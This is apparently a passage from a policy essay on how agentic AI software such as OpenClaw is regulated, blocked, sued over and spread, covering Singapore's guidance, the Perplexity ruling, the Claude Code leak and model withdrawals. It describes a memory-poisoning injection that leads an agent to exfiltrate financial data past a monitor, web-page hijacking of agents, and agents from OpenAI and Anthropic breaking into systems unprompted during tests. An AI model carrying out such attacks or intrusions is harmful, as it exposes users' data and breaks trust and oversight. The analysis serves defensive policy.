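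None of these restrictions banned OpenClaw in general. In the same weeks, the Longgang district of Shenzhen was consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan, about $289,000, for developing OpenClaw applications. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax had launched compatible tools. So the authorities were restricting agents where a mistake could expose state secrets or put customers' money at risk, and proposing to subsidize them elsewhere.

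Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, said that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies with extraordinary speed, but that people were adopting OpenClaw and similar tools even faster. She said this in the week of the warnings, too early to judge their effect. The warnings may have worked well inside government offices, where the state owns the computers and can discipline the staff, but they gave private users at home little reason to stop.

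### Employers and Singapore's guidance

Private employers have similar power over their own computers. According to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-generated summary of news reports, major technology companies including Meta banned OpenClaw over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour. The summary does not give the terms of the bans or indicate how well employees obeyed them. Meta has since launched its own personal agent, Muse, so it evidently objected to having OpenClaw on its systems, not to agents in general.

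Singapore chose to advise businesses rather than ban agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework in January, and the ministry called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, install technical controls and make users responsible. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that each agent should have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or a user, which is similar to Chan and colleagues' identifier.

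In May the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency behind the framework, applied it to OpenClaw. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) shows how far the program's ordinary settings were from the framework's standards:

- OpenClaw runs with all the permissions of the person who installs it. Unless that person turns on sandboxing, it can open any file they can, including stored passwords and keys.
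- In a shared chat channel, it may take instructions from anyone who can post there.
- It keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart.
- By late April, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, over ten of them critical.

Its long-term memory creates a subtler problem. An attacker might get it to remember to gather all financial data in one place when preparing a report. A second message, perhaps weeks later, might tell it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each instruction looks reasonable, but the next time the owner asks for a financial report, the agent sends the data to the attacker. A monitor that examines messages one at a time would probably miss this.

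IMDA's best advice is to put the controls where the agent cannot change them. An instruction to ask before deleting files is just more text in the model's input, and the model may lose it. This seems to have happened with Summer Yue's instruction about her emails. A separate program that blocks deletions until a person approves them works even if the model loses the instruction. The agent can also use a placeholder instead of a real password. Another program checks the request and then inserts the password, so the agent has no password to leak.

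An organisation with a security department could follow most of this advice. Few hobbyists would run OpenClaw on a separate computer, replace its credentials regularly and test whether it stops when they refuse permission. IMDA says that users have to trade safety against helpfulness, and people who install a personal assistant usually want it to be helpful.

### Websites and payment systems

Websites can enforce their rules without relying on users to be diligent. By October 2026, many had started to block agents, according to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which excerpts a report from The Verge. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons, and Delta Air Lines stops them from booking tickets. Yelp admits agents only if it is paid for its data. Amazon blocks Muse, and users have reported that agents from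 OpenAI and xAI have similar trouble there.

This is good evidence that services can restrict agents without a new law or knowing who built them. But the services are protecting their own interests, which may differ from the public's. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon wanted outside shopping agents to "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" while it was testing its own agent that buys from other companies' websites.

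A site can list the automated visitors it does not want in a file called robots.txt, but as Digiday explains, the file is advisory, so it stops only programs that follow it. Detecting an agent that poses as a person is harder, and even a fairly accurate test can block more people than agents. Suppose a shop's site gets a million visits a day, 10,000 of them from disguised agents, and its test catches 95 per cent of visits from agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of visits from people. It would block 9,500 visits from agents and 9,900 from people.

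Shops also block agents they want to admit. *The next hurdle for AI agents* (ClawBeat, 2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that Muse failed tests meant to confirm that visitors are human at Walmart, one of Meta's partners. *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that agents also depend on some of the same page descriptions as the software disabled people use to browse. A crude block on programs that read those descriptions could therefore shut out disabled people too.

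Businesses that want agents as customers are building separate ways for them to buy. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reported that Walmart customers will be able to approve each purchase or let the agent spend freely up to a limit. Stripe, a payments company, asks Muse's users to approve the total for every purchase. Where a shop does not accept Stripe's payment service, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card for that purchase. The agent never sees the owner's real card details. Because the virtual card cannot pay for anything else, it works as a control even if the agent misunderstands its goal or an attacker deceives it.

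A common standard would let a shop recognise agents it has never dealt with. Visa (2025) introduced a protocol for verifying shopping agents, and Payments Dive reported that Mastercard and Google had followed with an open standard for proving that a user authorised a purchase. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported that Meta, Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and four other companies were developing another standard in October 2026. This one should let businesses tell agents from people and see what the agents do on their sites. BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined.

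Too many standards could emerge. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), the body behind a rival standard, announced in April that Amazon, Meta and Stripe were joining its technical council. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's technical rules, also has a proposal for a working group on agents. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to related proposals for the internet's basic protocols, saying the changes would make it too easy for websites to block lawful automated visits.

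### Who "accesses" a website when an agent does

Amazon also tried to keep agents out by suing Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that the Assistant was not welcome and had blocked it. Perplexity got around the block by not sending the label that would have identified the Assistant, according to Masnick (2026) in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law. But You Might*.

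Amazon sued under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal act makes it illegal to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. In a civil case, Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. A district court ruled for the company in March 2026 and barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban.

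Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains why the technical design mattered. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions that the user's computer carries out on Amazon's site. Since Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help. Because the Assistant is, in their words, "a tool, not a person", it could not itself have broken the law.

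According to Stockopedia, one judge had suggested a different analogy at the hearing, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity walks in. The court might favour that analogy for an agent that acts with more autonomy or contacts a website directly from its maker's servers. The court also judged only how likely Amazon was to win, and the case continues. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that Amazon's next attempt to restore the ban failed in September.

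The ruling weakens one way to enforce identifiers, at least in the western states. A website can still block agents technically, as Amazon does, but it may not be able to use anti-hacking law against a company whose agent gets around the block. Companies also now have a legal reason to route their agents' actions through users' computers, which makes it harder for websites to tell the agent from its owner. OpenClaw already runs on the user's computer, so the court's reasoning would probably protect its developers.

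Users are more exposed because, as the judges noted, Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman said that ordinary people may break the law without knowing it if every site's terms are strictly enforceable, but that a site that has clearly refused agents has little legal support if they are not. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

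### Agents that nobody told to break in

It is harder to tell who is responsible when no user asked for the harmful act, as in the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during tests. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer.

Criminal charges seem unlikely because, as Masnick explains, the anti-hacking act requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. He compares the incidents with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread out of control and disabled much of the early internet. A court convicted Robert Morris, but he had written and released the worm himself, and it did far more damage than these incidents did.

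A victim could instead sue for negligence, which does not require intent. The victim would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open. Logs would help prove what happened, and published guidance such as Singapore's could help a court decide what reasonable care involves. An owner who gave OpenClaw administrator privileges and left it running unattended would have ignored several of IMDA's recommendations.

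### The EU AI Act and software without a company behind it

The EU AI Act regulates agents as AI systems and has no separate category for them. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of work, so someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer.

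An agent framework that volunteers publish for free can fit none of these definitions. Supplying software counts as putting it on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity. The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they serve a high-risk purpose, involve a prohibited practice or come under certain transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Developers may lose the exemption if they make money from the software, for example by selling technical support.

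If a hobbyist installs such a framework at home, the Act may not make anyone responsible for how the agent works. The maker of the underlying model has duties, but they cover the model and not what other people's scaffolds do with it. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive has a similar gap. It treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

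But if a bank adapts the same code to assess people's creditworthiness for loans, that is a high-risk use. By giving the software that purpose, the bank can become its provider under the Act, and would then need to manage the risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. The Act already follows much of the argument for regulating use, and it places few obligations on the hobbyist.

### A bank, a hobbyist and an attacker

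Suppose a bank uses an agent to process loans, a careless hobbyist installs OpenClaw on a home computer and lets it handle email and shopping, and an anonymous attacker runs an agent on a downloaded model and wants to cause as much damage as possible.

| Instrument | Bank | Careless hobbyist | Anonymous attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Yes, regulators can insist on one | Only if the software adds one or a shop demands it | No, or a false one |
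| Monitoring by the model's provider | Yes, if the model is hosted | Yes, if the model is hosted | No |
| Activity logs | Yes, and auditors can read them | Only after changing OpenClaw's default settings | Only the victims' own logs |
| Checks by cloud companies | Yes, on rented computers | No | Only for a large operation on rented computers |
| Blocks and spending limits | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the agent can pose as a person |
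| Employers' rules | Yes | Only at work | No |
| Liability after the harm | Yes, up to what the bank can pay | Yes, but there is little money to collect | Only if the police find the attacker |

A rule about agents is easy to apply to a bank, because the bank has a licence to lose and supervisors already inspect its records. The same goes for hospitals, airlines and other regulated businesses, where agents will do much of their serious work.

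The most useful safeguards for hobbyists are those that require no effort from them. A single-use card limits a foolish purchase whether or not its owner has read IMDA's advice, though it doesn't protect against deleted emails or leaked files. Safer default settings would help more, but EU law may not require the volunteers who choose those settings to change them.

Most of the measures in the table would not stop an attacker. An attack still needs some services, such as email accounts, servers or a way to receive stolen money, and each gives a chance to catch the person behind it, as with human criminals. But a rule about which agents a service may admit has little effect on an agent that breaks in. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and requiring an identifier would not have kept them out once they had found a weakness. Against such an agent, the victim has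 to rely on ordinary computer security.

### Liability for a catastrophe

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful before anything goes wrong, but it works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by d, and the disaster would cost H. The precaution is worth d × H a year to society. What it saves the company in expected damages is only

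q × d × min(H, A)

where q is the probability that a court holds the company responsible, and A is the most the company can pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

For example, a disaster might cost $100 billion and a company might be worth $2 billion. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual risk of the disaster from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent is worth $900 million a year to society. If a court would hold the company responsible half the time, the precaution saves the company only $9 million a year, so a company that cares only about money will not pay for it.

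Identifiers and logs raise q. Even if q were 1, the precaution would save the company only $18 million. It would pay for itself only if the company had about $5.6 billion to lose. A government could raise A by requiring insurance, and an insurer that had to pay for disasters would want to see precautions before selling a policy. But insurers may refuse to cover a risk they cannot estimate, and no policy can make up for a catastrophe that kills most of the people it was meant to compensate.

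Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by punishing dangerous conduct before it does harm, as they do with drunk driving. They could fine a company for running a powerful agent without monitoring, even if the agent had done no harm. Inspectors would need to know where such agents are running. The leading AI companies are few and easy to find, so this could work well for them. It would do little about the attacker in the table, who wants to cause harm, has almost nothing to lose in court and gives inspectors no reason to visit until the agent has acted.

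## Whether agent software can be stopped from spreading

A government could try to stop agent software from spreading instead of waiting until an attacker's agent has done harm. GitHub, where Richards published AutoGPT, is an American company that can disable any project on its site, but the code is usually available elsewhere by the time anyone asks GitHub to act.

### How code escapes recall

Anyone with a GitHub account can fork a project, which creates a personal copy on GitHub's servers. They can also clone it, which downloads a copy to their computer, normally with its whole history of changes. GitHub can disable a fork, but it has no access to a clone, and whoever has the clone can publish the project again on another site.

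Removal therefore has to be almost perfect. If n people have copies and a takedown eliminates each copy with probability r, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − r^n

If each copy independently has a 99 per cent chance of being removed, the chance that at least one of 100 copies survives is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 copies it is practically certain. A single surviving copy is enough for the software to spread again, because people can duplicate it as easily as the original.

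Copies stored outside the United States or shared over peer-to-peer networks are also hard to remove. A takedown notice under American law has little effect on a foreign host, such as China's Gitee, and a peer-to-peer network has no operator to receive one. The US government had similar trouble in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country.

Even if somebody deleted every copy, a programmer who understood the design could write a new program that did the same job. For a large program, this used to take weeks or months, but a programmer using a coding agent can now have a rough version in one night.

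### A hundred lines of Python

A working scaffold can be very small, which makes it easier to rewrite. The developers of SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, publish a deliberately minimal one called *mini-swe-agent*. According to its documentation, the part that runs the agent takes about 100 lines of Python, and the code that connects it to a model and a computer adds a bit more. At 40 characters a line, 100 lines fill about two printed pages.

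The model's only tool is bash, a command line that programmers use to run programs. It needs no special tools for searching, editing or testing, because it can run ordinary programs that do these things.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each one, the agent has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. In July 2025 the developers announced on the SWE-bench site that their 100-line program had solved 65 per cent of the problems. By September 2026 the same program solved 97.0 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 96.4 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI, a company that tests models, has stopped running the benchmark on new ones because scores have so little room to rise.

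Vals AI also tested two models in their makers' own commercial scaffolds:

| Model | Scaffold | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

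The free scaffold solved slightly more problems than the commercial ones, though the gap for Opus 4.8 is only 14 problems and could be due to chance. But it took about four times as long and cost two to three times as much. On this test, the companies' extra engineering seems to have made their scaffolds faster and cheaper to run. That matters much more to a business with thousands of programmers than to someone who wants one agent for one purpose.

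The benchmark probably overstates how well simple scaffolds work. Its problems are clearly described, and a person would need less than an hour each for 455 of the 500. An assistant that runs for weeks, answers messages and remembers its owner's preferences needs more than a bare loop. *mini-swe-agent*'s developers did later report that it beat Claude Code and Codex on another programming test, DeepSWE, but they have an obvious interest in the result.

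For containment, a scaffold's size matters more than its exact scores. Nakajima had GPT-4 write BabyAGI in 2023, and current models are far better at programming. Even if a government deleted every published copy of a 100-line scaffold, anyone with access to a coding model could generate a new one the same afternoon.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, is at the opposite extreme. In March 2026 its scaffold had about 512,000 lines. Many of them were for features that had little to do with the basic loop, including remote control from a phone, dozens of unreleased features and a virtual pet called Buddy.

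On 31 March Anthropic published all of this by accident. Companies often compress a program's code before distributing it and keep a separate file, called a source map, that lets their programmers trace the compressed code back to the original. According to Trend Micro, a security company, Anthropic's build software generated a source map by default, and the settings for the public package did not exclude it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files on Anthropic's cloud storage. The leak did not include the models, and Anthropic, which blamed human error, said the release had exposed no customer data.

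Anthropic then tried to get the code back:

- **February 2025.** An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in a similar way. Anthropic removed the software and took the public code down, as Fortune (2026) recalled.
- **March 2025.** Anthropic sent a copyright notice about Claude Code, and GitHub (2025) disabled a network of 438 repositories, which are projects' folders of code.
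- **31 March 2026.** Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file in the new release. Within hours people had copied the source across GitHub.
- **That night.** Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the agent in Python and published the result as Claw-Code, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. It drew 100,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in a single day, as Evren, in *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*, reports.
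- **By 1 April.** GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its notice to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others.
- **2 April.** The Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said the company had not meant to hit legitimate forks, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).
- **30 April.** Claw-Code was still online.

Evren says the rewrite came before the takedown request. Slashdot, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says it came after, and that the programmer wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. According to Jenkins, Anthropic's competitor xAI donated credit to Jin for its Grok model, which Jin said had "greatly helped" with the rewrite.

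### What the takedown achieved

GitHub said it had processed takedown notices for an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", as quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. A network is a project together with all its forks, and this one included many forks of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. One belonged to a developer known as Theo, who had only edited an add-on there. Some reports nevertheless give the impression that GitHub removed 8,100 copies of the leaked code, including The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* and Heise's *Claude Code Leak*, which mentions more than 8,100 takedown requests.

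The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects American websites from liability for their users' copyright infringements if the websites remove material when its owner complains. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the owner normally has to identify every fork that infringes. But if a network has more than 100 repositories, the owner can check a representative number and swear that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent. GitHub may then disable the whole network, as it did with the 438 repositories in 2025.

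Anthropic's corrected claim covered 97 repositories, 1.2 per cent of those GitHub had disabled. The Innovation Attorney, in *The Claude Source Code Leak*, credits the notices with removing thousands of direct copies from GitHub, which is hard to reconcile with a final list of 97.

The takedown still helped Anthropic somewhat. Exact copies became harder to find on the site where most programmers look for code, and a reputable company would now hesitate to build a product on one. But The Innovation Attorney notes that people had also put copies on decentralised platforms that no single takedown could reach. Anthropic also could not recall copies downloaded to private computers. Competitors had seen its plans for longer autonomous tasks, better memory and teams of agents, and could use those ideas without keeping any of the code.

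In several respects the leak was an easy case for containment. The owner badly wanted its code back and had a legal claim, and the main host cooperated within about a day. A government trying to suppress an open-source framework would be in a worse position, because the developers have already given everyone permission to copy it. The government could make publishing or possessing the code a crime, which would deter more people than a copyright notice. That might keep a framework out of companies and app stores, but I doubt it would remove a program that thousands of people had already downloaded.

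### Why copyright does not protect a design

Copyright covers only the way a programmer wrote the code. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, explains that people can generally study somebody else's program, work out how it functions and write something similar. To stop them, the owner would need a patent, which takes much longer to get. Two agent scaffolds can both send a model its goal, run the command it returns and store the result without sharing a line of code.

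It is less certain that Claw-Code is legal. Programmers who want to avoid a lawsuit traditionally use a "clean room", in which one group studies the original and describes what it does, and another group, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. Jenkins doubts that an AI-assisted rewrite achieves the same separation. She thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, an adaptation that normally needs the owner's permission, as a translation of a novel does. The people behind Claw-Code say it contains none of Anthropic's proprietary code. No court has compared the two programs.

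Anthropic's claim to the original also has a weakness, because American copyright requires a human author and Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. Courts have refused protection to a picture whose creator named an AI as its only author, but Evren points out that no court has yet applied that reasoning to the output of a coding tool. A programmer who chose the architecture and rejected several drafts would have a better claim than one who accepted the result of a single request.

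The same method works on software that was never leaked. In early 2026 a developer had Claude rewrite chardet, an open-source program that detects how a text file encodes its characters, and published the new version under a more permissive licence. Other programmers objected that the AI might have learned from the original. The dispute ended without a court ruling. If courts side with the people who rewrite software, owners will have even less power to contain a design than Anthropic had. A ruling for the owners would make rewriting riskier for companies but might not deter anonymous hobbyists.

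### OpenClaw's first year

OpenClaw spread with its author's full consent. Peter Steinberger started it on his own (he is profiled in Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*), and it was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) dates its public release to November 2025, but it became widely known only in late January or early February 2026. By 15 February, the founder of ai.com, who had paid $70 million for the web address, was advertising an easy-to-use version of it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison suspected that this product did not exist yet, since visitors could only reserve a username.

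On the same day, OpenAI hired Steinberger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). The move to a foundation took a while. The Information described volunteers still running the project and trying to keep up with demand, while companies wanted something they could rely on.

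The foundation now exists as a non-profit with a full-time team. In its announcement, OpenClaw named OpenAI as a major donor and described a group inside OpenAI, led by Steinberger, that works on improvements for both OpenClaw and OpenAI. By November 2026 the foundation had a chief architect, Vincent Koc, an early maintainer, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

Wang and colleagues counted more than 330,000 GitHub stars for OpenClaw in the spring. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a blog post, put the number at about 389,000 in September. In August, Cochran's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), published on GitHub's own blog, called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

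GitHub stars are a poor guide to how many people run a piece of software, because anyone with an account can give one without installing the program. Claw-Code had more than 193,000 stars and 109,000 forks by June, according to GHTrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). Yet its developers described it as closer to a public exhibit than a product, and recommended two other projects for real work.

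Commercial products are better evidence that people use OpenClaw. Nvidia offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's open models and a more secure environment to run them in. According to OpenClaw's announcement, Siemens, Cadence, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes are using it to build agents for engineering work such as checking chip designs. The announcement is the foundation's account of its own success and doesn't include a count of users, but large companies would not normally build on software they expected to disappear.

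In November 2025 Steinberger could have prevented OpenClaw from spreading by keeping it to himself. Within three months he no longer could, because other people had the code and some had started businesses with it. By September users also had an alternative, Nous Research's Hermes Agent, which had grown from about 6,000 stars to 243,000 in six months. Shutting down OpenClaw now would therefore be unlikely to leave people without an agent. Hermes may owe some of its popularity to the excitement about OpenClaw, so its rise does not prove that somebody else would have started the craze without Steinberger.

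### Where someone can still intervene

Four kinds of organisation still have some influence over how agent software spreads.

| Who has control | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosts, such as GitHub | Disable a project, its forks and the accounts behind them | Other hosts, private copies and independent rewrites |
| Package registries, such as npm | Withdraw a version so that nobody can install it from there | Programs that people have already installed |
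| Add-on marketplaces, such as ClawHub | Scan, reject or remove add-ons | Add-ons from elsewhere and the framework itself |
| Maintainers, such as the OpenClaw Foundation | Fix flaws and change the default settings | Forks and users who do not update |

Code hosts have the most drastic powers. GitHub disabled 47,228 repositories in 2025 in response to 2,661 copyright notices, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. That is about 18 repositories per notice. Nearly half of the year's removals fell in August and November, which suggests that a few large complaints against much-copied projects account for most of the total.

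GitHub is somewhat reluctant to use these powers, however. If a complaint concerns only part of a repository, the user gets about one business day to make changes. A user who thinks the complaint is mistaken can send a counter-notice, and GitHub restores the code unless the copyright owner reports within 10 to 14 days that it has gone to court. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the American music industry complained that the program bypassed copy protection. GitHub later restored it, and it is still there. The US Supreme Court recently gave hosts more freedom to side with developers by ruling in Cox v. Sony that hosts are not automatically liable for what their users copy.

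The DMCA procedure also can't be used to remove software for being dangerous, because GitHub accepts only copyright complaints through it. To remove an agent framework for safety reasons, GitHub would have to apply its own terms of use or obey a court or government. It has shown no wish to act against OpenClaw, whose maintainers it celebrated on its blog.

A package registry distributes programs that users can install with one command. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version of Claude Code from npm, the main registry for JavaScript programs, so anyone who had not yet downloaded it could no longer get it there. GitHub also runs npm, and the form used for Anthropic (2025), another of the company's notices about Claude Code, has a question about whether the claim concerns GitHub or npm. One company could therefore cut off two of the easiest ways to get an agent framework. Determined users would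 still find a copy, but many casual users would probably give up.

Marketplaces can do more to make agents safer than to limit their number. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26 per cent of about 31,000 publicly available agent add-ons had at least one security flaw. These flaws are mostly a different problem from the password-stealing add-ons that Koi Security found, because a careless author can leave a flaw without meaning harm. A marketplace could refuse add-ons with known flaws, and most users would benefit without doing anything.

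The maintainers have a similar advantage, because many people accept whatever the official version does. If the OpenClaw Foundation made sandboxing and permanent logs the default, it could correct two of the weaknesses that Singapore's regulators found, at least for users who install the update. But faulty updates reach those users too. In April, two troublesome releases led Steinberger to publish an explanation titled "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week". A government could work with the foundation much more easily than with a lone developer, because the foundation now has staff, donors and a reputation. But a government could also frighten the foundation into closing, which would leave the code in existence with nobody responsible for repairing it.

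### Whether spreading code spreads danger

Many people would reply that the spread of agent software matters little, because a scaffold can be no more capable than the model it uses. On this view, Claw-Code's 109,000 forks pose little danger without a capable model.

Vals AI's results support much of this argument. With the same minimal scaffold, the weakest model on its list, Command A, solved 7.8 per cent of the problems and the strongest solved 97.0 per cent. Changing the scaffold but keeping the model changed the score by only about three to six percentage points. AutoGPT's history also supports the argument, since agents became useful mainly because the models improved.

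A widely available scaffold removes the delay between a new model and a new agent. OpenClaw works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, so a user can switch an agent to a better model on the day it is released by changing a setting. Mowshowitz would welcome this, because it keeps an agent overhang from building up. When a company that sells access to its models releases a capable one to the public, it is in effect releasing a capable agent, whether or not it supplies a scaffold.

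A scaffold can also affect how safely a model behaves even if the model's benchmark score stays the same, which the objection overlooks by considering only capability. The scaffold determines which files an agent can open, whether it has to ask before acting and what record it leaves. OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack that ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions can make its models far less likely to break into other systems. Somebody who copies a scaffold can remove such restraints.

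Popular frameworks also put their own users at risk. Wang and colleagues report that Oasis Security found a flaw that let a malicious web page take over an OpenClaw agent on a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page. An attacker could use a flaw like that against everyone who had installed the affected version. The vulnerability would be in the scaffold, but the damage would depend partly on the model, since a more capable one would carry out the attacker's instructions more competently.

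The reply is largely right about the worst cases. Preventing people from copying scaffolds would do little to keep a catastrophic agent from appearing, because a builder with a sufficiently powerful model could write the loop in an afternoon. But the reply is wrong about everyday cases, because fixing the most popular scaffolds would prevent many smaller accidents. The organisations in the table can make those fixes without stopping anyone from copying the scaffolds.

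Claw-Code shows how much of the power to stop an agent stays with whoever runs the model. According to the instructions for UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, a later version of the project, a person who wants to use it with a hosted model has to enter an API key, a password that identifies a paying customer. If the key comes from Anthropic, whose scaffold Jin rewrote, every step the agent takes goes through Anthropic's servers, and the company can refuse it. But UltraWorkers also explain how to connect the program to a model on the user's own computer, where there is no key for anyone to refuse.

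## Whether restricting the underlying models would restrict agents

In 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for almost three weeks, and Anthropic separately made it much more expensive to run Claude through the agent OpenClaw. Neither step ended any kind of agent, because users could switch to other models, including some that run on their own machines.

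### Who can train a frontier model

Very few organisations can train the model that a highly capable agent needs. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names three American companies with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among those developing frontier models. Just Security expects that most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build one from scratch.

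Training a model takes far more computation than using it. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, training takes about 6ND operations, while running the finished model takes about 2N for each token it reads or writes. Training therefore takes as much computation as running the model on

6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens. For Llama 3.1, 3D is 45 trillion tokens, enough for about 110 million agent runs of 400,000 tokens each.

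Training Llama 3.1 would take one data-centre chip about 2,850 years at a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, while 16,000 such chips could finish in 65 days. A company that wants that many chips needs a supplier, a building and a large power connection, each of which a government can inspect or refuse, but someone who only wants to run a finished model needs none of these.

After President Biden's order on AI in late 2023, CEPA, a Washington think tank, saw early signs that officials would base export controls on models' computing power. In January 2025 his administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that it also covered the weights, or trained parameters, of some models. The rule excluded weights that anyone could download, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

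Whether chip controls have worked is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of restrictions failed to give American models a lasting lead over Chinese ones, and that the gap narrowed. They suspect the controls contributed to this by pushing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. But nobody knows how those companies would have done with unlimited chips, so the gap may have narrowed despite the controls.

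A limit on training compute also needs regular tightening. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^25 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later, and a limit still set at 10^25 would no longer cover it. Developers can reduce computation further by distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers. A chip inspector could do little to stop distillation, but the stronger model's provider could refuse to answer if it recognised what the customer was doing. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones.

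### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that wanted to find and repair software weaknesses. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

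Anthropic had spent part of the spring trying to remove Claude Code's leaked source code from the internet, but copies survived. Customers lost access to Fable 5 at once because they had only ever connected to it, without having a copy.

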